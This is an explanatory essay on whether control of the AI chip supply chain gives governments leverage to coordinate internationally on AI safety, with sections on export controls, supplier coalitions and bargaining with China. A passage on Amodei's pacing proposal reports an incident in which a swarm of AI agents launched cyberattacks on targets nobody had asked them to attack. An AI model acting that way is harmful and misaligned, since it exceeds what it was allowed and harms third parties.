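# Whether controlling the AI supply chain enables international coordination on safety

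## What the AI supply chain is and what it means to control it

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on a supply chain of minerals, chipmaking machines, chips, data centres and trained models. A few companies in a few countries dominate most links of this chain. The question is whether governments that control the chain can use that control to get states to coordinate on AI safety, or whether it makes coordination harder.

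Coordination means that states adjust their policies to one another, and the argument covers four fields where they might do so. Safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to test whether they do. Intellectual property concerns who owns chip designs, trained models and training data. Taxation concerns which countries may tax the profits. Military standards would limit what armed forces let AI do.

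Some argue that governments that control the AI supply chain are best placed to coordinate on AI safety, and that writing international rules before they have that control would be premature. Others argue that states need common rules now, whoever controls the supply chain. A third group argues that control drives away the countries whose agreement matters most, China above all.

### The stages of the chain

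Governments have not agreed on what the AI supply chain includes. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), an issue brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, urges the US government to adopt a definition, because one that is too broad spreads effort thinly and one that is too narrow misses risks. The stages that matter most for control are the chokepoints, where there are so few suppliers that they can deny others access.

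China holds a chokepoint at the start of the supply chain, in rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need. It has already used them to bargain. Chung recounts in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that Washington agreed to a one-year suspension of its restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies, and Beijing suspended its controls on rare earth exports in return.

The next part of the supply chain is the machines that make chips. Factories print the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which draws patterns on silicon with light of very short wavelength. As of 2024, only ASML of the Netherlands made EUV machines, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival is unlikely to appear quickly. But the monopoly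 covers only the newest generation of machines. China can still buy some older deep ultraviolet machines, and Chung cites industry experts who think these are good enough to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

American companies lead in chip design. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but that figure excludes the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google's own chips are equivalent to almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick for AI chips. The world total is around 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so Nvidia's share of all AI computing power must be well below 90%. Google is also American, so this changes little about the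 US government's legal reach. In China, Huawei designs its own AI chips, and by early 2026 it had overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

Nvidia owns no chip factories and orders its chips from manufacturers, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market is still growing and reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures include simple chips, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the chips that matter for AI. For the more advanced production processes, Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share of the contract market at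 about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies split nearly the whole market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to market research reported in the Korean press (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Although their individual shares changed a great deal over the year, the combined share of SK hynix and Samsung, which are both under South Korean law, rose only from 79% to 83%.

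The finished chips go into data centres, where they supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. The United States accounted for 78% of the AI compute that buyers acquired in the first half of 2026, according to an Epoch AI finding reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is between 5% and 10%, depending on the data and on what one counts.

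The chain ends with the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some of the best-known developers own little of the computing hardware they use. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Revenue shares would be misleading at this stage because many users pay the developer nothing and download open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. Brackett reports that in 2025 downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face, a large online library of models, overtook those of American models.

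### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

An AI developer needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Policymakers have targeted compute first because it has properties that the other inputs lack. Sastry and colleagues describe four of them.

Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields, with power and cooling to match. In 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres that could draw more than 100 megawatts, and satellite images would reveal most sites of that kind. But an operator could hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant. Even after finding a site, an inspector would not know which models run there unless the operator reported them or someone looked inside.

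Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it. A chip that is doing one job is not available for another. By contrast, once a researcher publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

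Unlike the talent of a research team, compute can be quantified by counting chips and looking up their speed. Lawmakers can therefore write compute thresholds into law. For instance, the European Union's AI Act places stricter duties on models above 10²⁵ operations of training compute, as *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) explains.

The fourth property is concentrated supply, which strengthens the other three. A government has few producers to watch, and high barriers to entry make it hard for new ones to emerge elsewhere when one stops selling.

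Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and rate no other input high on any. They rate trained models much lower than compute. A single copy of a model runs on fairly little compute, its owner may publish it, and thieves may steal it. A government that controls compute can therefore limit who trains frontier models, but it has much less control over who uses a model that already exists.

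### Three kinds of control

"Controlling" the supply chain can refer to different powers, often held by different governments. One is power over production. In practice companies own the factories, but the government of the country where they operate has legal power over them and can subsidise, ration or stop their output. Another is export licensing, which lets a government decide who receives a product, sometimes even when a foreign company makes it.

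The remaining power is switching off access to a cloud service or a model, which works on customers who only use the product over a network. A company that rents out chips can end a customer's access overnight, whereas a seller cannot stop a buyer from using a chip for years after the sale. For this reason, Chung argues that American companies should lease compute to China instead of selling it chips.

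The company that runs the service can cut off access, and governments have to use the law to make it do so. American law was slow to cover remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre abroad without owning the chips. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress in 2025 that controls on physical exports did not cover it (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The US export control office issued a rule to close that gap only in November 2026 (BIS, 2026).

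Along the chain, the three powers fall out roughly like this:

| Stage | Who has most of the production | Who can license exports | Who can switch off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | China | China | Does not apply |
| Most advanced chipmaking machines | Netherlands | Netherlands; United States in part | Does not apply |
| Chip design | United States | United States | Does not apply |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | Taiwan; United States for advanced AI chips | Does not apply |
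| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | South Korea; United States in part | Does not apply |
| Data centres | US companies, at home and abroad | United States, for the advanced chips inside | The cloud company, under the law of its home and host countries |
| Models | US companies for leading closed models; Chinese companies for open-weight downloads | No specific US control on model weights since November 2026 | The developer for closed models; nobody for open weights |

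The United States comes closest to holding all three, but other countries make the best chipmaking machines, most of the chips and most of the memory. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each control a chokepoint that the United States depends on, but none of them has a cloud industry as large as the American one. China can withhold rare earths, and it has given away AI models that it can't take back.

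Together, the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control nearly every critical point in the advanced chip supply chain, Chung writes. A coalition can therefore control the supply chain if its members agree on how to use their positions in it. This is part of the appeal of Pax Silica, the AI supply chain coalition that Washington launched in December 2025.

### How an export control reaches goods made abroad

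An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or services go to listed countries or users. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. BIS can list a product, such as chips above a certain performance level. It can also put a company on its Entity List and then refuse licences for sales to that company.

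The foreign direct product rule can extend American export law to a Taiwanese factory's sales to a Chinese customer, which the law would not otherwise reach. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it passes two tests, which BIS calls product scope and country scope.

An item passes the product test if its maker produced it directly from American technology or software of a specified kind, or if the plant it comes from, or a major component of that plant, is itself a product of American technology. The country test depends on where the item is going. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists several versions of the rule, with different tests. In the general national security version, the item has to be going to a country on one of three lists, one of which includes China.

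Suppose that TSMC makes an advanced AI chip in Taiwan for a Chinese company. No American firm designs, makes or sells the chip. But TSMC makes it with machines that contain American technology, so it passes the product test if it is powerful enough to be on the control list. The country test excludes almost nothing here, because advanced computing chips have their own version of the rule, separate from the national security one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this version applies to every destination in the world. Whether a chip that falls under American law needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer, and TSMC would need one for a sale to China.

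This lets the United States veto a sale between two foreign companies without owning any part of the factory. In December 2024 BIS extended this method to more of the equipment that makes advanced chips, and added controls on some high-bandwidth memory.

The US government built up these controls in steps. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) traces them from chipmaking equipment for China in 2019 to AI chips in 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with a framework that capped compute exports to most countries. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including a control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

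A government can also grant licences, as Washington did in early 2026 when it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under conditions. Being able to grant or withhold something another state needs gives a government leverage, meaning it can change that state's choices. A ban that no concession could lift would not provide this leverage.

BIS's legal authority extends further than its ability to enforce it. BIS depends on foreign companies to check their customers, and Chung points to a compliance failure at TSMC through which Huawei got millions of advanced chips. It also depends on allied governments, because a buyer refused in one country will try another.

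### A scale of coordination

Two governments that swap test results and two governments that let inspectors into each other's data centres are both coordinating, and evidence that states will do the former says little about the latter. It helps to have names for the steps in between:

1. Shared research: governments exchange safety findings, test methods and reports of incidents, and nobody gives up any freedom of action.
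2. Common standards: governments agree on principles or tests that each may follow or ignore. The G7's Hiroshima Process, through which its members coordinate their approaches to AI, is mostly of this kind.
3. Matched national rules: each state passes and enforces its own law in step with the others, as allies do when they adopt parallel export controls.
4. A binding treaty: states accept legal duties to one another, but each relies on its own intelligence and on what the others report to find out whether they comply.
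5. A treaty with inspections: an international body does the verification, that is, it checks that the parties keep the agreement.

A pacing agreement, in which states limit how fast AI capabilities advance, would need at least a binding treaty and probably inspections, because each side would gain so much by cheating. Cooperation on tax could achieve a lot through matching national rules.

Coordination also varies in how many states take part. Bernabei and colleagues distinguish coordination among a subset of states, such as the United States and its allies, from global coordination. A strict treaty among three allies might do less for safety than a loose standard that both the United States and China follow, so for any piece of evidence, it matters which states took part as well as how much they agreed to.

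At the top of the scale, the usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. Bernabei and colleagues describe a possible equivalent for AI, which would track the flow of chips around the world and check whether developers' use of compute matches what they claim to be doing. They note that seven years passed between the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material in 1946 and the speech by President Eisenhower that began serious talks. Negotiating the agency's statute took three more years, and bringing it into force took another. They think governments do not have that long with AI.

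## The case that control of the supply chain makes coordination possible

Some people think control of the supply chain could bring about coordination faster than a treaty open to every state. They argue that the governments that hold the chokepoints should first agree among themselves, then offer chips and models to states that accept safety rules and withhold them from states that refuse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for a coalition of this kind since 2024. In October 2026 the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed a version aimed at China.

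### Where the argument comes from

In 2018 the investor Ian Hogarth predicted in *AI Nationalism* that governments would come to treat machine learning as a source of national power. They would protect their own AI companies, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. He called semiconductors arguably the weakest link in China's AI strategy, and noted that China was spending $260 billion a year on importing them, more than it spent on oil. His list of policies for ambitious states ranges from research grants to nationalising companies, but it does not include denying chips to a rival.

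Hogarth wanted AI to become a global public good, under an organisation that would be a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He thought it naive to expect states to go there directly, and expected a period of nationalism first. He argued that the stronger smaller countries such as the UK, Canada, Singapore and South Korea became in the short term, the more likely AI was to become a public good later. He also wanted investment in international organisations to begin at once. His essay therefore supports the idea that national strength could come before cooperation, but it does not suggest that a few suppliers should set the terms, and his argument about smaller countries is close to the opposite of that.

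That second idea appears in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposes an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The entente would use military superiority as pressure and offer a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, until its adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. In January 2026, Amodei listed chip export controls among the ways democracies should outpace autocracies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. His company, Anthropic, would also gain commercially from keeping chips away from its Chinese competitors.

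The fullest design is in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which describes a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile uses of AI, and reject its use for repression. Democracies would join first, followed by countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the coalition's standards, and ideally by the whole world. Amodei argues that even if some regimes stay out, the coalition puts democracies in the best position to contain and outcompete them. Since members would benefit either way, an outsider might reasonably wonder whether they would prefer to bring the remaining countries in or to outcompete them.

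Over the summer of 2026, Amodei became convinced that AI was also advancing too fast. AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps in response. Frontier developers would give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei adds that the steps need not come strictly in that order.

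In November, Amodei restated the last step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he said in December he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

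In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Goldstein assume that China will not sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that a deal has to bind both sides, and that Washington has to give Beijing a reason to prefer it to racing. They propose threatening to throttle China's supply of chips. Salib and Goldstein would make the controls part of the negotiation, whereas Amodei would keep them in place while the talks go on.

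### Fewer governments have to agree

A treaty open to all 193 members of the United Nations needs 193 governments to join, and any that stay out can undercut the rest. For advanced chips, an agreement among the five supplier governments that Chung lists would cover nearly the whole supply chain. Only ten pairs of governments would have to come to terms with each other, compared with more than 18,000 pairs in a group of 193.

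The task is easier still because a developer needs every stage of the chain, so suppliers can stop it by all refusing at any single stage. The Dutch government alone could block the sale of EUV machines, and South Korea and the United States together could block high-bandwidth memory. The five governments could therefore disagree about a good deal and still be able to deny a buyer the most advanced chips.

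Coordination among companies is also easier when there are few of them. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht sets out what American developers would have to do to slow down together. They would need to agree on what counts as paced development, find a way to check it, and get the government to write the result into law so that nobody defects. He thinks that if one major developer did defect, almost as much risk would remain as if none had slowed down. A government that licenses chips and has legal power over the large cloud companies could act against a developer that refused to slow down, because most developers rent their compute from those companies.

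This saves a lot of negotiating over rules that only the suppliers and their companies have to follow. It saves less over a pacing agreement, which would achieve little without China. The five governments would still have to negotiate with China, and at most they would gain the ability to present a common position.

### Access can depend on safety

A government that licenses exports can attach conditions that the buyer must accept, and someone then checks whether the buyer meets them. If the buyer does not, the government refuses the next shipment or tells the cloud company to end the rental. This arrangement suits AI because buyers keep coming back. Newer chips do more work for the same money and power, and a growing developer needs more of them each year, so the supplier can grant access in instalments and retain leverage over the buyer.

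The US government already attaches conditions to chip sales. Rules from January 2026 require Chinese buyers to show that they have "sufficient security procedures" and to promise not to use the chips for military purposes, according to a Reuters report quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. These conditions cover who holds the chips and what they are used for, but neither requires buyers to make their AI models safe.

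The coalition could base a safety condition on the rules that Amodei proposed in June for American developers. Under those rules, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, and developers would have to protect their model weights from theft. A country that wanted the coalition's chips would have to adopt the same tests. Confirming that it had done so, for instance with chip registries and data centre inspections, is a separate and hard problem.

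Chip licence conditions have a large advantage over a bare treaty because a state that breaks them loses access to chips its own companies want, while a state that breaks a treaty may face nothing worse than criticism. The supplier can also act alone and quickly, without a vote in an international body, although this makes it harder for the buyer to trust the supplier.

### A lead gives the leader time

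If the leading developers are well ahead of their rivals, they can slow down for safety's sake without falling behind. Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, now that models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

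Under his plan, democracies can slow down on their own only by the length of the lead that American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). They can use this lead only once, and if they slow down by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

Export controls appeal to people who think this way because any restriction that slows the rival gives the leader more time to be careful. As a hypothetical example, suppose the leader is ahead by twelve months of progress. If the leader stops completely and the rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up in twelve months. If a chip shortage cuts the rival to three-quarters speed, catching up takes sixteen months, and at half speed it takes twenty-four. The difference is greater if the leader slows down without stopping. With the leader at half speed, a rival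 at full speed catches up in two years, a rival at three-quarters speed takes four, and a rival at half speed never catches up.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the American lead over China is far too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would turn to slowing China down only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, whereas Salib and Goldstein would have the threat ready from the start.

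Bauschard complains that nobody specifies what the lead is in. One country might have the best model while the other has more AI at work in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that a gap matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example when one side can launch cyberattacks that the other cannot detect. This is a fair objection to broad claims about who is "ahead", but it is weaker against the narrower claim that a developer with a lead in frontier models has time to test for longer before it releases the next one.

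A lead makes only the leader more careful. For the two sides to coordinate, the rival has to conclude that it cannot win by racing, and the leader has to be willing to trade away part of its lead. These requirements are in tension. The leader has to stay ahead to have time for safety work, but if Salib and Goldstein are right, China will not sign anything that keeps it behind permanently.

### Outsiders pay a price

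Outsiders are a familiar problem in climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so each country would rather leave the cutting to others. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a carbon price and put a small, uniform tariff on imports from countries that stay out. In his model, groups that made deep cuts held together only if they penalized outsiders, and even a small penalty was enough to hold a large group together.

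Much of AI safety has the same structure. Suppose a country would have to spend 4 to test its models properly, and its own share of the extra safety would be worth 1. It does better to stay out of the club and benefit from other countries' testing, unless its losses from exclusion would exceed 3.

Amodei's coalition is a club in this sense, and he says it should become "less and less attractive to be outside it". Besides chips, he says members would get shared defences against cyberattacks and common approval of medicines that AI helps to discover. A state would lose more by staying out as more of its trading partners joined.

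*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a related arrangement, a club that requires states to meet safety standards before they can sell into its market. A government with many rich customers and no chip factories could run one, so clubs depend less on control of the supply chain than the other mechanisms do.

A chip club also has a weakness that Nordhaus's club avoids. Tariffs raise money for the countries that charge them, which makes tariffs easy to keep up, whereas a supplier that withholds chips loses the sale, and a buyer that finds another supplier escapes the penalty.

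### The threat in numbers

Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on how a rival weighs its options, and a small example shows when a threat of this kind can work. Suppose that a rival government puts a value on three outcomes:

- R, refusing the deal and still getting chips freely, is worth 10.
- A, signing a pacing agreement and getting chips, is worth 7. The rival gives up some speed, although it gains something because the other side slows down too.
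- D, refusing the deal and losing the chips, is worth 4.

The deal therefore costs the rival 3, and losing the chips costs it 6. If it signed and still got no chips, it would suffer both losses and be left with 1. The supplier can follow one of three policies:

| Supplier's policy | Value to the rival of signing | Value to the rival of refusing | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sell | 7 | 10 | Refuses |
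| Always withhold | 1 | 4 | Refuses |
| Sell only if the rival signs | 7 | 4 | Signs |

Under the first two policies, the rival gets the same chips whether or not it signs. Refusing therefore leaves it better off by 3, the amount it gives up by accepting the deal. Only the third policy gives the rival a reason to sign.

American policy has at times come close to both of the policies that fail. *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, as saying that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". Such controls may well slow a rival's military, which was a large part of their purpose, but the United States cannot then offer to lift them in exchange for an agreement. By the same logic, keeping export controls in place while talking to China, as Amodei wants, protects the American lead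 but gives Beijing no reason to agree to anything. His coalition does offer access to states that meet its standards, but China would qualify only if it gave up AI-powered repression as well as accepting safety rules, which is much more than a pacing agreement would require.

The Trump administration instead loosened chip controls. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell some less advanced chips to China. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) points out that the deal raised revenue for the US government, whereas earlier chip policy had rested mainly on national security. That December the administration gave China access to more chips "while getting little in return", according to The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025).

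The US administration has treated access to chips as something to trade, and in the 2025 talks China linked its controls on rare earths to American restrictions, including those on Nvidia's H20 chip, according to RANE (2025), a risk consultancy. This is evidence that the United States can use access to chips to bargain with China. But the administration traded this access for revenue and relief from China's controls, and it can't trade the same access again for safety.

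The example also supports Salib and Goldstein's starting point. If a one-sided agreement fixed China in second place, so that signing was worth only 3 to it, China would refuse even if it lost the chips, because refusing would still be worth 4. Threatening to cut off chips can make a rival accept a deal it mildly dislikes, but not one that is worse for it than having no chips.

The supplier needs less leverage if the rival becomes more willing to make a deal for its own reasons. Singer expects that Beijing's opposition to slowing down may soften once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the example, such evidence would lower the value of racing and raise the value of a deal, and if both came to 8, the supplier would hardly need a threat.

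### Two promises the supplier has to keep

So far the rival has believed everything it is told, but in practice it has to guess. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that it will lose the chips if it refuses, and *q* its estimate of the chance that it will keep getting them if it signs. Refusing is then worth 10 − 6*p* on average and signing is worth 1 + 6*q*, so signing is better when *p* + *q* is more than 1.5.

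A rival that is certain about the threat (*p* = 1) will therefore still refuse unless it thinks the supplier is more likely than not to keep its side of the deal. If it puts the threat at 80%, it needs to put the promise above 70%. A supplier that always withholds has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, and one that always sells has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, so both total 1, short of the 1.5 needed. In general, signing has to raise the rival's chance of getting chips by more than (R − A) / (R − D), which is what the rival gives up by accepting the deal divided by what it would lose without the chips, and equals one half here.

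The threat to stop sales is hard to believe when carrying it out would also hurt the supplier. American companies would lose money, and China could respond by withholding rare earths. The National Interest article identifies fear of trade disruption as the force reshaping American strategy, and a government with that fear may not carry out its threat. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes Washington as having to choose between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of its controls. A conditional threat needs some of both. Washington has to be willing to sell to China if it signs an agreement, and it has to enforce its rules well enough that China cannot get the same chips through smugglers or foreign data centres if it refuses.

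The supplier's promise to keep selling may be the harder part of the bargain to make credible. Once the rival has slowed down, the supplier has what it wanted, and the rival has lost ground that it cannot quickly recover. The supplier could then demand more in return for further sales, or a new president could take Sullivan's view and end them. No court could make either government keep the bargain.

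Recent American conduct makes an offer of American compute harder to trust. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) recounts that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. Customers in friendly countries lost access too, and a Chinese official weighing such an offer would surely remember it. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes the Trump administration as "auctioning access to the highest bidder" without a coherent strategy, which gives buyers little assurance about next year's price.

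The two sides could ease the problem by moving in small steps, with America sending a shipment after each period in which China kept to the limits, so that neither would lose much if the other cheated. Washington cannot switch off a chip that China has bought, so selling chips makes its promise of access more believable but weakens its threat to cut off access. Leasing chips, as Chung recommends, would make a deal easier for America to enforce but give China less reason to sign one. Selling some chips at the start and leasing any added later might work better than either approach alone.

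China's hold on rare earths could also help coordination. If Washington broke its promise, Beijing could stop exporting them, so Washington would have a reason to keep its word. A supplier that needed nothing from the buyer would have no such reason. A deal needs both a strong threat and a believable promise, and more control strengthens the threat up to a point but then makes the promise less believable.

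### What the case assumes

The bargaining argument works only if losing the chips would be worse for China than signing for as long as the deal lasts. The evidence on this is mixed. RANE reports that Beijing insisted on including high-bandwidth memory in any trade deal in 2025 and pressed hard for an end to controls on chip-design software, which suggests it valued access highly. But Reuters reports that after Washington approved chip sales, Chinese companies held off on completing them at Beijing's guidance. Reuters traced the change partly to something on the American side, without establishing exactly what, so it may reflect distrust of the terms as much as indifference to the chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* adds that the 2022 controls greatly sped up China's drive for self-reliance. As China's own chips improve, D rises. If D were 6 instead of 4, signing would have to raise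 the chance of getting chips by more than 75 percentage points, and at 7 no threat would work.

The case also depends on pressure not changing how much Chinese leaders value a deal. If they come to see any agreement reached under threat as containment, they will value it less, and a stronger threat can make a deal less likely. Beijing dismissed Amodei's September call as "fearmongering," an early sign that this could happen.

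The supplier then has to ask for safety measures, such as tests for biological weapons, because a government that controls a chokepoint could instead use its leverage to get revenue, minerals or a better trade balance. In September 2026, Leicht noted, Trump had indicated that he was not interested in pacing. By November the White House had produced an accord that, according to Amodei, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, so the administration's position may be shifting. Suppliers also have to act together, because a buyer that one of them turns away will try the next. Finally, somebody has to be able to check that the buyer keeps the terms.

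How many of these assumptions must hold depends on the goal. If the five supplier countries want common tests for their own developers, they need to care about safety and agree among themselves, and China's view matters little. A pacing agreement with China requires all of the assumptions to hold at the same time, for years.

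## The case that international rules would come too early, and the reply

Building a coalition of suppliers and bargaining with China could take years, and in the meantime governments have to decide whether to write international rules anyway. The US government, which controls more of the supply chain than any other, opposes global rules on AI. Other people want such rules eventually but think it is too soon to write them. Their case for waiting depends on whether later rules would be better.

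### What the US government has said

The first international AI summits, in Britain and South Korea, concentrated on safety. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance put opportunity first, warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to The Washington Times (2025). More than 60 countries, including China, signed a pledge at the summit to make AI safe, open and more widely available, but the United States refused. Vance did, however, say that trust required "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it.

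Britain also refused to sign, but complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. In the United States, Vance's speech pleased business and free-market groups. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift", and R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of precautionary regulation.

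Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, took a harder line at the UN Security Council in September 2025. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said, and he rejected "global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). According to the UN transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he argued that broad regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes the use of AI for tyranny more likely. He also counted "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said stand in the way of progress.

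In February 2026, Kratsios added to these reasons in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He said AI governance has to fit the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He argued that a focus on safety protects the companies already in the lead and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He also compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he thinks the world abandoned for decades.

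In June 2026, the administration won other governments' support for an alternative at the second summit of Pax Silica in Washington. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories say they want an approach to AI that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) counts 35 signatories and reports that they also committed to pro-innovation regulation and agreed to explore exporting AI technology together.

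Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who helped design Pax Silica, said it would shape an American alternative to initiatives such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to Brussels Report (2026). UN members adopted the compact, which includes commitments on AI governance, in 2024. At the same summit, Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, dismissed the "myth of AI global governance" through the UN and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). China had proposed such a body in 2025. By August, American officials had drafted a letter telling Pax Silica's signatories that they could not also join China's AI framework, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026).

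President Trump repeated the position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he told the other leaders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that he called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI, but its account described no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

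The United States does coordinate with other governments on AI rules. It encourages them to regulate lightly through their own laws, and MeriTalk reported that the US chief technology officer promotes performance-based rules abroad as an alternative to centralised global regulation. This is an attempt at common standards and matched national rules. The United States rejects an international body with power over AI and most rules meant to restrict AI.

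### "No rules yet" and "no rules ever"

People who think international rules are premature should be able to say what would make them timely, such as better evidence of the risks, a way to check that other states comply, or a coalition strong enough to get China to negotiate. Kratsios names no such condition. His argument that AI governance must be local would still apply if scientists understood the risks perfectly. He is therefore opposed to an international body ever making rules for AI.

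Other American statements are more ambiguous. Vance worried that regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", which is partly a point about timing. Outside government, the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, takes a position close to "no binding rules yet". It thinks Washington was right to avoid a one-size-fits-all AI law, but also wants the government to help develop international norms through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

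The case for waiting on international rules fits the view that control should come first. On that view, the suppliers build up leverage and then use it to secure an agreement that China would not otherwise sign. An early treaty could also restrict the suppliers. In the Security Council debate, China's representative urged states to reject "decoupling" and the severing of supply chains. If a global framework adopted that principle now, it could forbid the export controls that give the suppliers their leverage.

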